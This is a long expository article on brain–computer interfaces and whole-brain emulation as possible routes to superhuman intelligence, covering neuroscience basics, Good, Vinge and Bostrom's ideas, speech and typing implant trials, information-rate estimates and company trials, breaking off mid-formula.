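# Brain–computer interfaces and whole-brain emulation as routes to more advanced intelligence

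## Brains, computers and the routes to greater intelligence

A brain–computer interface is a device that records neural activity for a computer to use, stimulates neurons under a computer's control, or does both. Whole-brain emulation is software that reproduces a brain's internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail, and each running instance is called an emulation. Medical interfaces already ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease or let paralysed people communicate, but nobody has emulated a human brain. Writers on the future of intelligence have proposed both technologies as ways to start from a human brain and produce minds more capable than any living person's. The alternative is AI built from scratch, which engineers train or program without copying any particular brain, and which has lately advanced much faster than either.

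### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

Neurons are the cells that take in signals from the physical world, process them and send commands to the rest of the body. They signal mostly in spikes, which are electrical pulses about a thousandth of a second long that travel down a neuron's output fibre. A synapse is the junction where that fibre meets another neuron. An arriving spike usually triggers the release of a chemical there, which makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with experience. This change is called plasticity, and learning and memory depend on it. A brain model that leaves out the rules governing these changes, known as the brain's update rules, can respond to signals but can't learn from them.

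A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the discussion forum LessWrong, compares a scan of a brain's connections and their strengths to the weights of an artificial neural network, the numbers that training adjusts. The memo relied extensively on the AI model Claude for its estimates and writing. The comparison is useful, but a connectome alone holds less information than a set of weights. It may not show how strongly neurons connect, and it contains no update rules.

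*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a technical survey by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), gives neuron and synapse counts for several species. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons and 6,200 synapses, and a fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and a human has about 86 billion, more than a thousand times as many. Nobody has counted all the synapses in a human brain, but the usual figure of over 100 trillion seems reasonable. A single neuron can make thousands or tens of thousands of synapses, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026), and an average of only 2,000 would give about 170 trillion.

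According to the Stanford review, it is also currently impossible to understand completely what each neuron is doing, and characterising even a single region of a mouse brain still takes tremendous effort. Proponents of emulation respond with a hypothesis, set out in *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), that copying a brain requires a full list of its parts and the local rules by which each part responds from moment to moment, but not an understanding of why the parts add up to thought. In the same way, someone can run an old console game on a laptop by reproducing how the console's chips behave, without knowing how the game works. Whether this is possible for brains depends on how much detail the parts list must contain, which nobody has settled.

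### A line from person to imitation

A brain–computer interface changes what goes into and comes out of a biological brain, but the person still thinks with that brain. Whole-brain emulation replaces the biological brain with a computer model of it. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), described the procedure in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article for The Conversation. Technicians would freeze a brain or vitrify it (turn it into a glass-like solid), cut it into thin slices, and scan the slices with an array of microscopes. This would destroy the original brain. Image-recognition software would extract the map of connections. Engineers would then combine the map with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a large enough computer.

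A brain emulation matches the brain's inner causal processes as well as its outward behaviour. A program that matched only the behaviour would be an imitation. For example, an AI trained on everything a person had written and said might answer as that person would, even if nothing inside it resembled a brain.

In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the blogger niplav places biological humans, humans with interfaces, whole-brain emulations and human imitations on a spectrum, ordered roughly by speed and by how far the mind is integrated with digital systems. niplav adds that trustworthiness partly follows the same order, because an imitation seems much less trustworthy than an emulation when it acts "off-distribution", in situations unlike those it was built from.

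niplav offers this as a side-note and barely argues for it, but there is a decent argument to be had. If an emulation really reproduces the mechanism that produced a person's choices, the same mechanism is at work when the situation is new. An imitation has matched the choices on record, and many different mechanisms could have done that, some of which would behave very differently in a case that the record does not cover. This only helps if the emulation is accurate. Bostrom expected cruder copies to come first, and a distorted, human-ish mind might have no better claim to trust than a good imitation.

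The line also makes the steps look equal in size when they aren't. Someone with an implant is still the same living person, and the step from there to a copy running on a computer is far bigger than the step from no implant to an implant. The line doesn't measure intelligence either, since a copy at the far end could be less intelligent than the original person.

Emulation can also be placed on a spectrum of ways to build AI. Bostrom's (2009) short essay *Superintelligence*, which predates the book of the same title, arranges these from wholly unnatural techniques to designs modelled closely on the brain, with emulation as the extreme of biological imitation. Brain-like AI lies between the extremes and borrows the brain's design principles without copying any individual's brain. Bostrom thought that work towards emulation would probably contribute to brain-like AI before it produced even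 a crude emulation. If he was right, funding emulation could speed up a rival route to advanced intelligence.

### Good, Vinge and Bostrom

An argument by the British statistician I. J. Good makes this subject urgent. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design machines better than itself, those could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

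Proposals for machines more intelligent than people drew on the brain from the start. Good believed that designing such a machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, and he expected the first one to incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry".

It is a short step from an ultraintelligent machine to a better one, but a longer step to an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires each gain in ability to be enough to produce the next, even as further gains get harder to find, and Good's definition does not guarantee that. The reasoning does not depend on the first mind being a machine. In *SRG 4*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one commenter rewrote the passage with "person" in place of "machine" and asked whether it still worked. Another replied that an ultraintelligent wasp might far surpass every other wasp and still be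 unable to build a simple computer. That seems the right worry to have about enhanced people, who might likewise surpass everyone else without being clever enough to build a successor.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) listed four ways to reach superhuman intelligence: computers that become "awake", large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhumanly intelligent, and biological improvement of the human mind. He did not list whole-brain emulation separately. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

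He called the human-centred approach Intelligence Amplification and thought it very likely a much easier route than pure AI. He argued that the hardest development problems are already solved in humans, so building up from a working mind should be easier than working out what a mind is and then constructing one. He counted ordinary tools as amplification too, and thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any existing written intelligence test.

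Vinge's own figures for direct links into the brain, though, were less encouraging. He thought 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick from menus. Plugging into the optic nerve might give a million bits a second, but that would require knowing the fine structure of vision and placing an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. He considered adding a fast channel to a person's existing senses "vastly more intractable". His easier route was therefore easy mainly for screens, networks and teamwork, and became hard at about the point where it required a direct link to the brain. His comparison also assumed that anyone building AI would have to understand minds first, an assumption that systems that learn from data have weakened a good deal.

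By 2014 Bostrom had described five paths to superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. They were artificial intelligence, whole-brain emulation, biological enhancement (better nutrition, genetic selection), brain–computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. According to *SRG 4*'s summary of the chapter, he thought interfaces unlikely to produce superintelligence, because implants carry health risks, because eyes, ears and hands are hard to compete with, and because the brain probably has other bottlenecks. He considered emulation attainable through incremental progress in scanning, in turning scans into models, and in computing hardware. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, from the same series, gives his estimated date for emulation as very roughly mid-century.

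AI researchers disagreed sharply about emulation at the time. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports a survey in which Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, with more than one answer allowed. Emulation got 0% among the hundred most-cited AI authors and 46% among people who attended conferences on artificial general intelligence. The 0% is striking, but the 46% is weak evidence about the wider field because the conference-goers had selected themselves for interest in such ideas.

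Bostrom concluded from his list that having many paths to superintelligence makes its eventual arrival more likely. That holds only to the extent that the paths can fail separately, and a commenter on *SRG 4* objected that they are not independent and that only the digital ones look realistic. The objection has some merit, since emulation and AI both need powerful computers. niplav also expects progress in interfaces to help emulation by improving the understanding of living brains, which means that trouble with interfaces would hold emulation back. With this much in common, the five paths raise the chance of success less than five independent ones would.

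### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could be superintelligent. Brain–computer interfaces and whole-brain emulation differ a lot in which of these they could provide.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example is an emulation on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage from his book in which an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one running at a million times does a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. These figures are about right, since four hours at ten thousand times human speed is equivalent to about four and a half years, and eight hours at a million times to a little over nine hundred. The physical world does not speed up to match. Bostrom imagines a mind running at ten thousand times human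 speed watching a dropped teacup fall for several hours, though from table height it would be closer to one. An emulation that needed the result of a laboratory experiment would have the same kind of wait.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of anything that exists now. The nearest present example is a large company, though AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* notes that Bostrom reserved the term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any current human group. Adding members helps most when a task can be split into parts. The reading group entry *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it ten times faster, but ten people searching at once would find it only slightly sooner than one.

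A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter. Bostrom compares this difference in intelligence to the gap between humans and other animals. Vinge had earlier distinguished minds that are only faster from minds that are qualitatively smarter, calling them "weak" and "strong" superhumanity. He asked whether a thousand years of very fast dog thought would add up to any human insight.

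Given good enough hardware, emulation would supply speed most directly. It would supply numbers almost as directly, since anyone who can run one emulation can run copies by buying more computers. It would not supply quality by itself, because a faithful copy of a person is exactly as clever as that person, and somebody would have to edit it to make it cleverer. Bostrom believed each form could eventually lead to the others, so that a fast mind might use its extra years to design a better one. Vinge's example of the dog is a reason for caution. A human researcher can study how minds work, which a dog can't, but the wasp example leaves doubt about whether that is enough.

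Interfaces offer less of a gain in speed, because the neurons stay biological. Enthusiasts hope for a small gain in quality, from implants for perfect recall or fast arithmetic, for example, or for a collective intelligence made of linked brains. One reader of niplav's post proposed wiring people together to create such a collective. Bostrom had already objected that each brain represents concepts in its own way, so sending a thought directly from one brain to another seems infeasible without some means of translation.

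### What decides how much the routes matter

Brain–computer interfaces work as medicine, but it does not follow that a device that restores a lost ability can raise a healthy person above the normal range. Whole-brain emulation is at an earlier stage. Carboncopies, an organisation that works on emulation, points out that there is still no validated working model of any brain, even for animals with a few hundred neurons, although complete connectomes now exist for the fruit fly and the zebrafish. One reason is that researchers do not yet know which biological features a faithful model needs. Another, according to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, is that the ability to map a brain's wiring has advanced faster than the ability to record activity across it.

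The timing of emulation matters relative to that of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* defines AGI as able to do any cognitive task at least as well as humans, while Bostrom's article for The Conversation used a milder test, doing most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that human emulation is likely a few decades away. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring fields. More funding could speed up such a small field a great deal, but emulation could also come too late to affect how AGI turns out.

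Greater intelligence raises the problem of alignment, which is making an advanced system pursue what its designers or humanity intend. Good saw the difficulty in 1965. In a passage that Vinge quotes, he wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Minds that start out human might seem to avoid this problem because they would already have human values. Vinge had hoped that amplifying people would be the clearly safer route, but he had given up that hope by the end of his essay. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplified individuals would form a rather sinister elite. Vinge himself noted that humans have competitiveness that evolved over millions of years, and that a creature built from scratch might turn out to be much more benign.

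## How brain–computer interfaces read and write, and how much they carry

Nearly every implant that has let a paralysed person type, talk or move a cursor works by reading. It records neurons that would normally drive muscles, and a computer decodes the attempted movement, such as moving a finger or saying a word, rather than the person's thoughts in general. Interfaces that write, by stimulating neurons, have been in medical use for longer, but the signals they put into the brain are much cruder than those that reading devices get out.

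### From electrical signals to text

*A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) describes a speech implant that illustrates each step of reading brain signals. The participant was a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. She could still make sounds but not intelligible speech. She tried to say sentences shown on a screen.

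An electrode whose tip is close enough to a neuron detects that neuron's spikes as brief jumps in voltage. Sensors further away can't separate the spikes of single cells, so they record field potentials, the summed electrical activity of many neurons. Willett's electrodes were in the brain tissue, so they could detect spikes. The computer reduced the voltage on each electrode to a couple of features, such as how often it crossed a set threshold, and smoothed them over short stretches of time.

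Every 80 milliseconds, a decoder used these features to estimate the probability of each phoneme (the basic sounds of a language). The decoder was a recurrent neural network, a type that carries information forward from one moment to the next, and it was trained on recordings in which the researchers knew what the woman was trying to say. A language model combined the phoneme probabilities with the statistics of English, chose the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000, and put them on the screen as she went along.

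The signals drift from day to day, so the decoder needed regular retraining. Each day of testing began with another 260 to 480 practice sentences. Recording them and retraining the decoder took 140 minutes on average. By the last day, the training set held 10,850 sentences.

Much of the accuracy came from the language model. Before it was applied, the decoder got about a fifth of the phonemes wrong. The final word error rate was 9.1% with a 50-word vocabulary and 23.8% with a 125,000-word one. This rate counts wrong, missing and extra words against the number intended. Phoneme errors were about equally common in both cases, so the gap came almost entirely from the size of the vocabulary. Willett and colleagues later reran the same 125,000-word recordings through a better language model, and the error rate fell to 17.4%.

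Some of a speech implant's accuracy therefore comes from knowledge of English rather than from the brain. That is fine for conversation with family, but knowledge of English would help much less with a password or an unusual name. It also makes the interface appear to extract more information from the brain than it does.

### Sensors from the scalp to the cortex

Devices that get closer to the neurons record more detail, at the price of more surgery.

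| Device | Position of the sensors | Signal | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalp (electroencephalography, EEG) | On the skin | Summed activity of very large populations, blurred by the skull | None |
| Blood vessel | In a vein beside the movement area | Summed activity of nearby populations | A catheter through a vein in the neck |
| Surface (electrocorticography) | On the brain, under the skull | Summed activity of the patch beneath each contact | An opening in the skull |
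| Penetrating | A millimetre or two inside the cortex | Spikes from one or a few neurons per electrode | An opening in the skull, and electrodes pushed into tissue |

Zanichelli and colleagues note that EEG can monitor the whole brain but can't resolve individual neurons or single spikes. It can still support a spelling device. According to *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a 2026 review, the usual designs show a grid of characters and detect which one the user is attending to. They do this using either the brain's response when that character lights up or brain activity that matches the frequency of its flicker. These designs are still slow, and users must be able to control their gaze.

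Electrodes on the surface of the brain do much better. In *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control*, Metzger, Littlejohn and colleagues (2023) used a dense sheet of them to decode the attempted speech of a person with severe paralysis of the limbs and voice. Their system was slightly faster than Willett's, which used penetrating electrodes, but had a far smaller vocabulary. A device can therefore be useful without recording single neurons.

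*An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-hour operation in which surgeons inserted four electrode arrays 1.5 millimetres into the cortex of a man with ALS. Each array is a square 3.2 millimetres across with 64 electrodes. If each of the 256 electrodes picks up a few neurons, the implant samples several hundred cells, or roughly one in a hundred million of the brain's neurons.

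This tiny sample is enough because of how the brain's movement areas are laid out. Willett and colleagues found signals for the jaw, larynx, lips and tongue mixed together within each small array, so a few square millimetres covered all of them. Location still matters a great deal. The team also had two arrays in part of Broca's area, which textbooks have long associated with producing speech, but found almost nothing usable there.

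More electrodes in a good location help. When Willett and colleagues varied the number of electrodes in their analysis, each doubling multiplied the word error rate by about 0.57. Card's implant had twice as many electrodes in the relevant region, which by that rule would have cut the error rate from 23.8% to about 14%. Card's actual error rate was 2.5%, so most of the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps better placement, better language models or a different participant.

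The number of electrodes in a device can also be misleading, because not all of them work. Neuralink, the implant company Elon Musk co-founded, inserts 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads. In its first participant, a number of threads pulled out of the brain within weeks, which reduced his control of the cursor until the company changed its recording software, according to Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’*. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports Musk's estimate that roughly 400 electrodes were giving signals in the second participant.

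### Counting bits

Speeds and error rates are hard to compare when one person moves a cursor and another attempts to speak. Researchers therefore also use the information transfer rate, the number of bits a second that a channel carries reliably after an allowance for errors. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For a device that offers N choices and picks the intended one with probability P, the standard formula for the bits in each selection is:

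B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

The first term is the number of bits a selection would carry if the device never made mistakes. The other two terms are negative and subtract the uncertainty that mistakes cause. For a keyboard with 32 keys and 90% accuracy, the sum is 5 − 0.14 − 0.83, or about 4.0 bits per selection. A user who makes one selection every two seconds sends about 2 bits per second. If the device picked keys at random, P would be 1/32 and the formula would give zero.

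The formula assumes that every choice is equally likely and that mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong options. Neither assumption holds for language, because some letters and words are far more common than others, and Willett's decoder mostly confused phonemes that the mouth forms in similar ways.

It also overstates the performance of inaccurate devices. With 32 keys and half the selections wrong, it still gives 1.5 bits per selection, although nobody could type that way, because each mistake needs a correction that is just as likely to fail. Cursor tests often use a stricter count that subtracts wrong selections from right ones, which in this case gives zero. Two figures in bits per second may therefore not be comparable.

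### Speech, typing and cursor control

In a later trial, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, decoded sentences that people only imagined saying. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes another trial, in which users typed by attempting finger movements that each stood for a key on an ordinary keyboard.

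| Trial | People | Sensors | Vocabulary (words) | Words a minute | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues | 1 | 128 penetrating electrodes | 50; 125,000 | 62 | 9.1%; 23.8% |
| Metzger and colleagues | 1 | Dense surface sheet | 1,024 | 78 | About 25% |
| Card and colleagues | 1 | 256 penetrating electrodes | 125,000 | 31.6 | 2.5% |
| Kunz and colleagues (imagined speech) | 3; 2 for the large vocabulary | 2 to 4 penetrating arrays each | 50; 125,000 | User's own pace | 14–33%; 26–54% |
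| Brown University (finger typing) | 2 | Penetrating electrodes | Keyboard | Up to 22 | 1.6% for the faster user |

For comparison, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a 2025 review, puts typing on a phone at 36 words a minute and natural conversation at 160.

Card's result is the most impressive of these, though not the fastest. The man was using the full vocabulary by his second day, and accuracy held up for more than eight months. He used the system for 248 hours of conversation, including video meetings for his job. His alternatives were a head-controlled mouse, at about 6 correct words a minute, and a skilled interpreter, at about 7. But the equipment was inconvenient, with connectors through the skin, a cart of computers plugged into the wall, and a researcher needed to start it up.

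The bit formula would rank Willett's speech implant above Card's. If each word counts as one choice out of 125,000, Willett's system carries about 12.5 bits a second and Card's about 8.6, because Willett's greater speed more than makes up for its errors. Most people would still choose Card's, since Willett's got nearly one word in four wrong. Both figures also greatly overstate the information sent, because English is so predictable. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that ordinary English text carries only about one bit a letter. By that estimate, Card's participant was sending under 3 bits a second.

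Imagined speech is harder to decode than attempted speech, but users preferred it because it took less effort. Kunz and colleagues recorded brain activity from four people and found that imagining a word produces a weaker version of the pattern for trying to say it. When they trained decoders on imagined and attempted versions of the same sentences, the decoders were more accurate on attempted speech for two people and about equally accurate on both for a third.

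The overlap raises the concern that a decoder could pick up private thoughts, and the experiments give it some support. While participants silently counted coloured shapes, the decoder picked up rising numbers, although nobody had told them to count in words. But when the researchers gave participants open-ended prompts, such as thinking about a favourite food or film quotation, the output was largely gibberish. The team also showed that a decoder can be trained to ignore imagined speech, and that users can lock and unlock the device with an imagined keyword.

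Typing has improved more gradually. *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis*, a 2022 paper, reported 29.4 characters a minute from a man who silently tried to say code words such as "alpha" for "a". An earlier implant that decoded attempted handwriting reached 90 characters a minute, and the 2026 finger-typing system reached 110. The participant who reached 110 had a spinal cord injury and could still speak, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. The participant with ALS, who needed the system more, was slower. Both used it at home, and it could be calibrated with as few as 30 sentences.

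Other recent work has tried to restore more than words. *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis* (2026) used surface electrodes to decode speech and gestures together and animate an on-screen body. In the live test, though, the user could choose from only ten phrases and ten gestures.

The best-known cursor figures come from Neuralink. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), an enthusiast site's digest of the company's publications, gives 8 to 10 bits a second as the average for an able-bodied person with a mouse. Neuralink says several participants have reached that range, and one passed 10 bits a second in his first week. It also says some have typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, which would be well ahead of the Brown University result. These figures deserve less weight than those in the table above, because they are a company's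 accounts of its own best users and lack the error rates and test conditions a trial paper would give.

Brain–computer interfaces now help people a great deal at about 10 bits a second, a tenth of the 100 that Vinge had in mind for stroke patients.

### Writing to the brain

Deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, is the most familiar way of writing to the brain. It sends regular electrical pulses to a deep region and can relieve tremor by changing how a circuit behaves, but the pulses carry hardly any information.

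Electrical stimulation of a sensory area of the brain can convey simple information. A small current in the visual cortex can make a blind person see a spot of light, called a phosphene. In *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array inserted in human occipital cortex*, Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues (2021) produced phosphenes in a woman who had been blind for 16 years. When they stimulated through several electrodes together, she saw patterns of spots and could recognise some letters, though this is still far from ordinary sight.

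Artificial touch has been more useful in practice. In *A brain-computer interface that evokes tactile sensations improves robotic arm control* (Flesher, Downey and colleagues, 2021), a paralysed man moved a robotic arm through electrodes in the movement area of his brain. When the robot's hand touched something, a second set of electrodes stimulated the area that handles touch in his own hand. With this feedback, his median time to pick up and move an object fell from about 21 seconds to about 10. The stimulation conveyed little more than contact and pressure, but that was enough because vision supplied the other information he needed.

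Optogenetics lets researchers control one type of neuron without affecting its neighbours, which electrodes can't do. Researchers give the chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, then switch them on or off with light. But this requires genetic modification and a way of getting light into the tissue, and almost all of the work on brains has been in animals. Focused ultrasound can reach deep regions through the skull without surgery, but it can only change activity broadly, across a patch of tissue millimetres wide.

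Writing to the brain is harder than reading from it, partly because reading requires only a small sample of neurons. Neurons in the movement areas carry overlapping information, so a few hundred of them reveal what the whole region is doing. To write a precise message, a device would have to make the right neurons fire at the right times without disturbing their neighbours. Cells for the tongue, lips and jaw are mixed together, which lets a small array read the whole mouth but also means that current spreading from any one electrode will activate cells for all three.

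Training a system to write is also harder than training one to read. A reading decoder learns from thousands of examples in which researchers know what the person was trying to say. Nobody has a comparable set of examples for writing, because nobody knows which pattern of spikes would give a particular person the idea of, say, a bicycle. Researchers have to stimulate the brain, ask the person what they felt, and adjust. They also have to keep the current low, because too much can damage tissue or set off a seizure.

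Few devices both read and write. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review, points out that current speech implants give no feedback through stimulation, so users have to check the output by looking or listening. One exception outside speech is an implant from the German company CorTec. Its chief executive says in Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* that a stroke patient used the same hardware for therapeutic stimulation and to control a computer, and that he knows of no earlier case. The stimulation was meant to help the patient recover movement and did not send him information.

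### Human trials in late 2026

On 25 November 2026 Neuralink said that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its LINK trial, which people with ALS may be eligible to join. Dent (2026) reported the announcement the next day in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*. A pivotal trial is the larger study a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. In *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, Silverman stresses that the FDA has allowed Neuralink to test the implant, not to sell it, and that the company has not said how many people will take part or when the trial will end.

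Neuralink had 12 participants in September 2025 and 21 by January 2026, according to a Reuters report that Human Progress quotes, and it now says it has more than 30. As of January, it said it had recorded no serious adverse events caused by the device.

The company's targets are much higher. It hopes to reach 140 words a minute in a separate speech trial called VOICE, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). On the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2024, Musk spoke of reaching 100 bits a second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years. Two years later, the company's published figure was a little over 10 bits a second, so reaching a million by 2029 would require about a 100,000-fold improvement.

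Synchron's Stentrode is the least invasive of the implants in human trials. It is a mesh tube that doctors guide through the jugular vein into a blood vessel over the brain's movement area. MedTech Dive reported that doctors placed it successfully in all six patients of an early US study. Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026), which draws on reporting by Wired, reports that ten people in the United States and Australia received the first version and used it to send messages, browse and shop online.

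The second version is wireless and has fewer electrodes. Synchron began testing it in spring 2026, but has since paused the trial because of a performance fault in the cable that carries signals from the implant. The company says it chose to pause without an order from the FDA and has found no safety problem. The pause delays the pivotal trial that Synchron needs before it can sell the device.

Paradromics, which makes a penetrating implant, received FDA permission in November 2025 for a small first study of restoring speech. The company advertises a rate of more than 200 bits a second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, and says this rate is 10 to 20 times what Neuralink or the academic trials have shown. The benchmark dates from before the company had given anyone a long-term implant, so it measures the capacity of the hardware rather than a person's use of it. A person might not be able to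 send information that fast.

Precision Neuroscience makes a thin film of electrodes that lies on the brain's surface. The FDA cleared it in April 2025 for up to 30 days of use, which is long enough for surgeons mapping the brain during treatment but not for someone who needs a permanent device. Merge Labs, which launched in January 2026 with OpenAI among its backers, hopes to reach neurons with ultrasound and engineered molecules instead of electrodes in brain tissue. At its launch it described a long research programme, with no product ready for trials.

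Chinese groups are developing several of the same designs. Tsinghua University and the company Neuracle built an implant called NEO that rests on the membrane around the brain and has let people with spinal cord injuries control a powered glove. In March 2025 a team in Shanghai put flexible penetrating electrodes into the brain of a man who had lost all four limbs, and within a few months he was playing chess and racing games on a computer.

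## Whether a direct link to a computer would make people much more intelligent

Neuralink's first uses are medical, but Musk has a larger aim for the company. Toh (2017), in *Elon Musk Outlines His Mission to Link Human Brains With Computers*, reported that Musk hoped to have a product for people with severe brain injuries on the market in about four years. His long-term aim, according to 2018 remarks quoted by Zheng and Meister (2024) in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, was a high-bandwidth connection that would let people be "symbiotic with AI". He said people have a "bandwidth problem" because communicating through the fingers is "just too slow".

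To get from there to people who can hold their own beside AI, the argument needs four premises:

1. People exchange information with machines too slowly, and this limits what they can do.
2. An implant could remove the limit.
3. A person joined to a computer in this way would think much better.
4. The pair could keep pace with AI as it improved.

The writer Tim Urban made the best-known popular case for a direct link in a 2017 essay, Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. In a line on organism.earth's *Tim Urban* page, he argues that being a cyborg depends on what a person can do, regardless of whether the ability comes from inside or outside the skull. That seems right, but it doesn't help the case for surgery. By that standard, a person with a good AI model on their phone is already partly a cyborg, and an implant has to add something the phone can't.

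Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had a different reason for wanting a merger. In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, he argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so people and AI should become one team. He called this "probably our best-case scenario". He wrote that the method might be electrodes, or "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". In 2025 he still wrote that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. By May 2026 his emphasis had changed, and The Nation (2026) quotes him saying that OpenAI wants tools to "augment and elevate people". His argument for a merger depends on people and AI coming to want the same things rather than on bandwidth, and a faster connection does nothing to bring that about.

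### The 10-bits-a-second estimate

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, think Musk has misjudged where the limit lies. They collected decades of measurements of how fast people take in information or act on it, and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second.

These estimates of human output count only differences that matter to the task. A very good typist copying a manuscript produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. By Shannon's estimate of one bit per character, that is about 10 bits a second. Hitting a key slightly harder adds no bits because it doesn't change the text.

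A typist may be slowed by the fingers, as Musk says, so Zheng and Meister looked for cases in which people only have to take information in. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. In one record solve the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second, and one who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5 bits a second.

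These contests are the best evidence against Musk's first premise, because competitors aren't using their fingers, so an implant couldn't help by replacing slow finger movements. But competitors have to remember what they see, so the contests may measure how fast people can store information rather than how fast they can think.

The figure of 10 is also rough. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 bits a second for simple choices to as much as 50 for recognising objects, with reading at 28 to 45. It lists speech at 39, although the method they used for the typist would give 13. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) gives both numbers and explains that 39 is the rate for the sounds of speech and 13 the rate for the words. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of three or four, but that hardly matters here, because Musk has talked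 of reaching a million bits a second.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, raised a different objection to the estimate. He told the New York Times that it leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would make the rate "vastly higher". But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks (Zimmer, 2024). Those are the tasks that matter for Musk's purpose.

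Matt Angle of the implant company Paradromics has a commercial interest in high data rates, but he makes a good engineering point in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He compares an implant to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. An implant may likewise have to record a great deal of brain activity to recover a few bits of intention reliably. Angle also argues that life is richer than the decisions people make in it. Someone who throws a ball at the left hoop when a cat appears on a screen, and at the right hoop for a dog, makes a one-bit choice each time, but the fun is in the seeing and throwing. This is a strong argument for restoring people's sight and movement, but it gives no reason to think that more electrodes would make anyone cleverer.

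A more serious possibility is that people have a fast inner stream of thought that they never express. Nobody has measured such a stream, and Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that existing measurements can't show whether one exists, because they all come from people doing fixed tasks with their natural bodies. Jiang doubts that reading it would help as much as enthusiasts hope, because a brain contains many words and actions that the person is only considering or has decided against, and the person still has to choose which to send. A decoder that reads more of them saves time by guessing better, but it also gives the person more candidates to accept or reject.

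Zheng and Meister also cite evidence that deliberate thought goes one step at a time. People given two tasks at once have to deal with the first before they can respond to the second, and even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one after another. Chess also shows that good thinking can produce output at a low bit rate. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so choosing one takes around 5 bits. A grandmaster who thinks for three minutes therefore sends about 0.03 bits a second, and sending the move more slowly, such as by post, would not make it a worse move.

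### How much time a faster link would save

The effect of a faster link on a whole task depends on how much of the task is communication. If a person spends a share *p* of the time communicating, and a link makes that part *s* times faster, the whole task speeds up by

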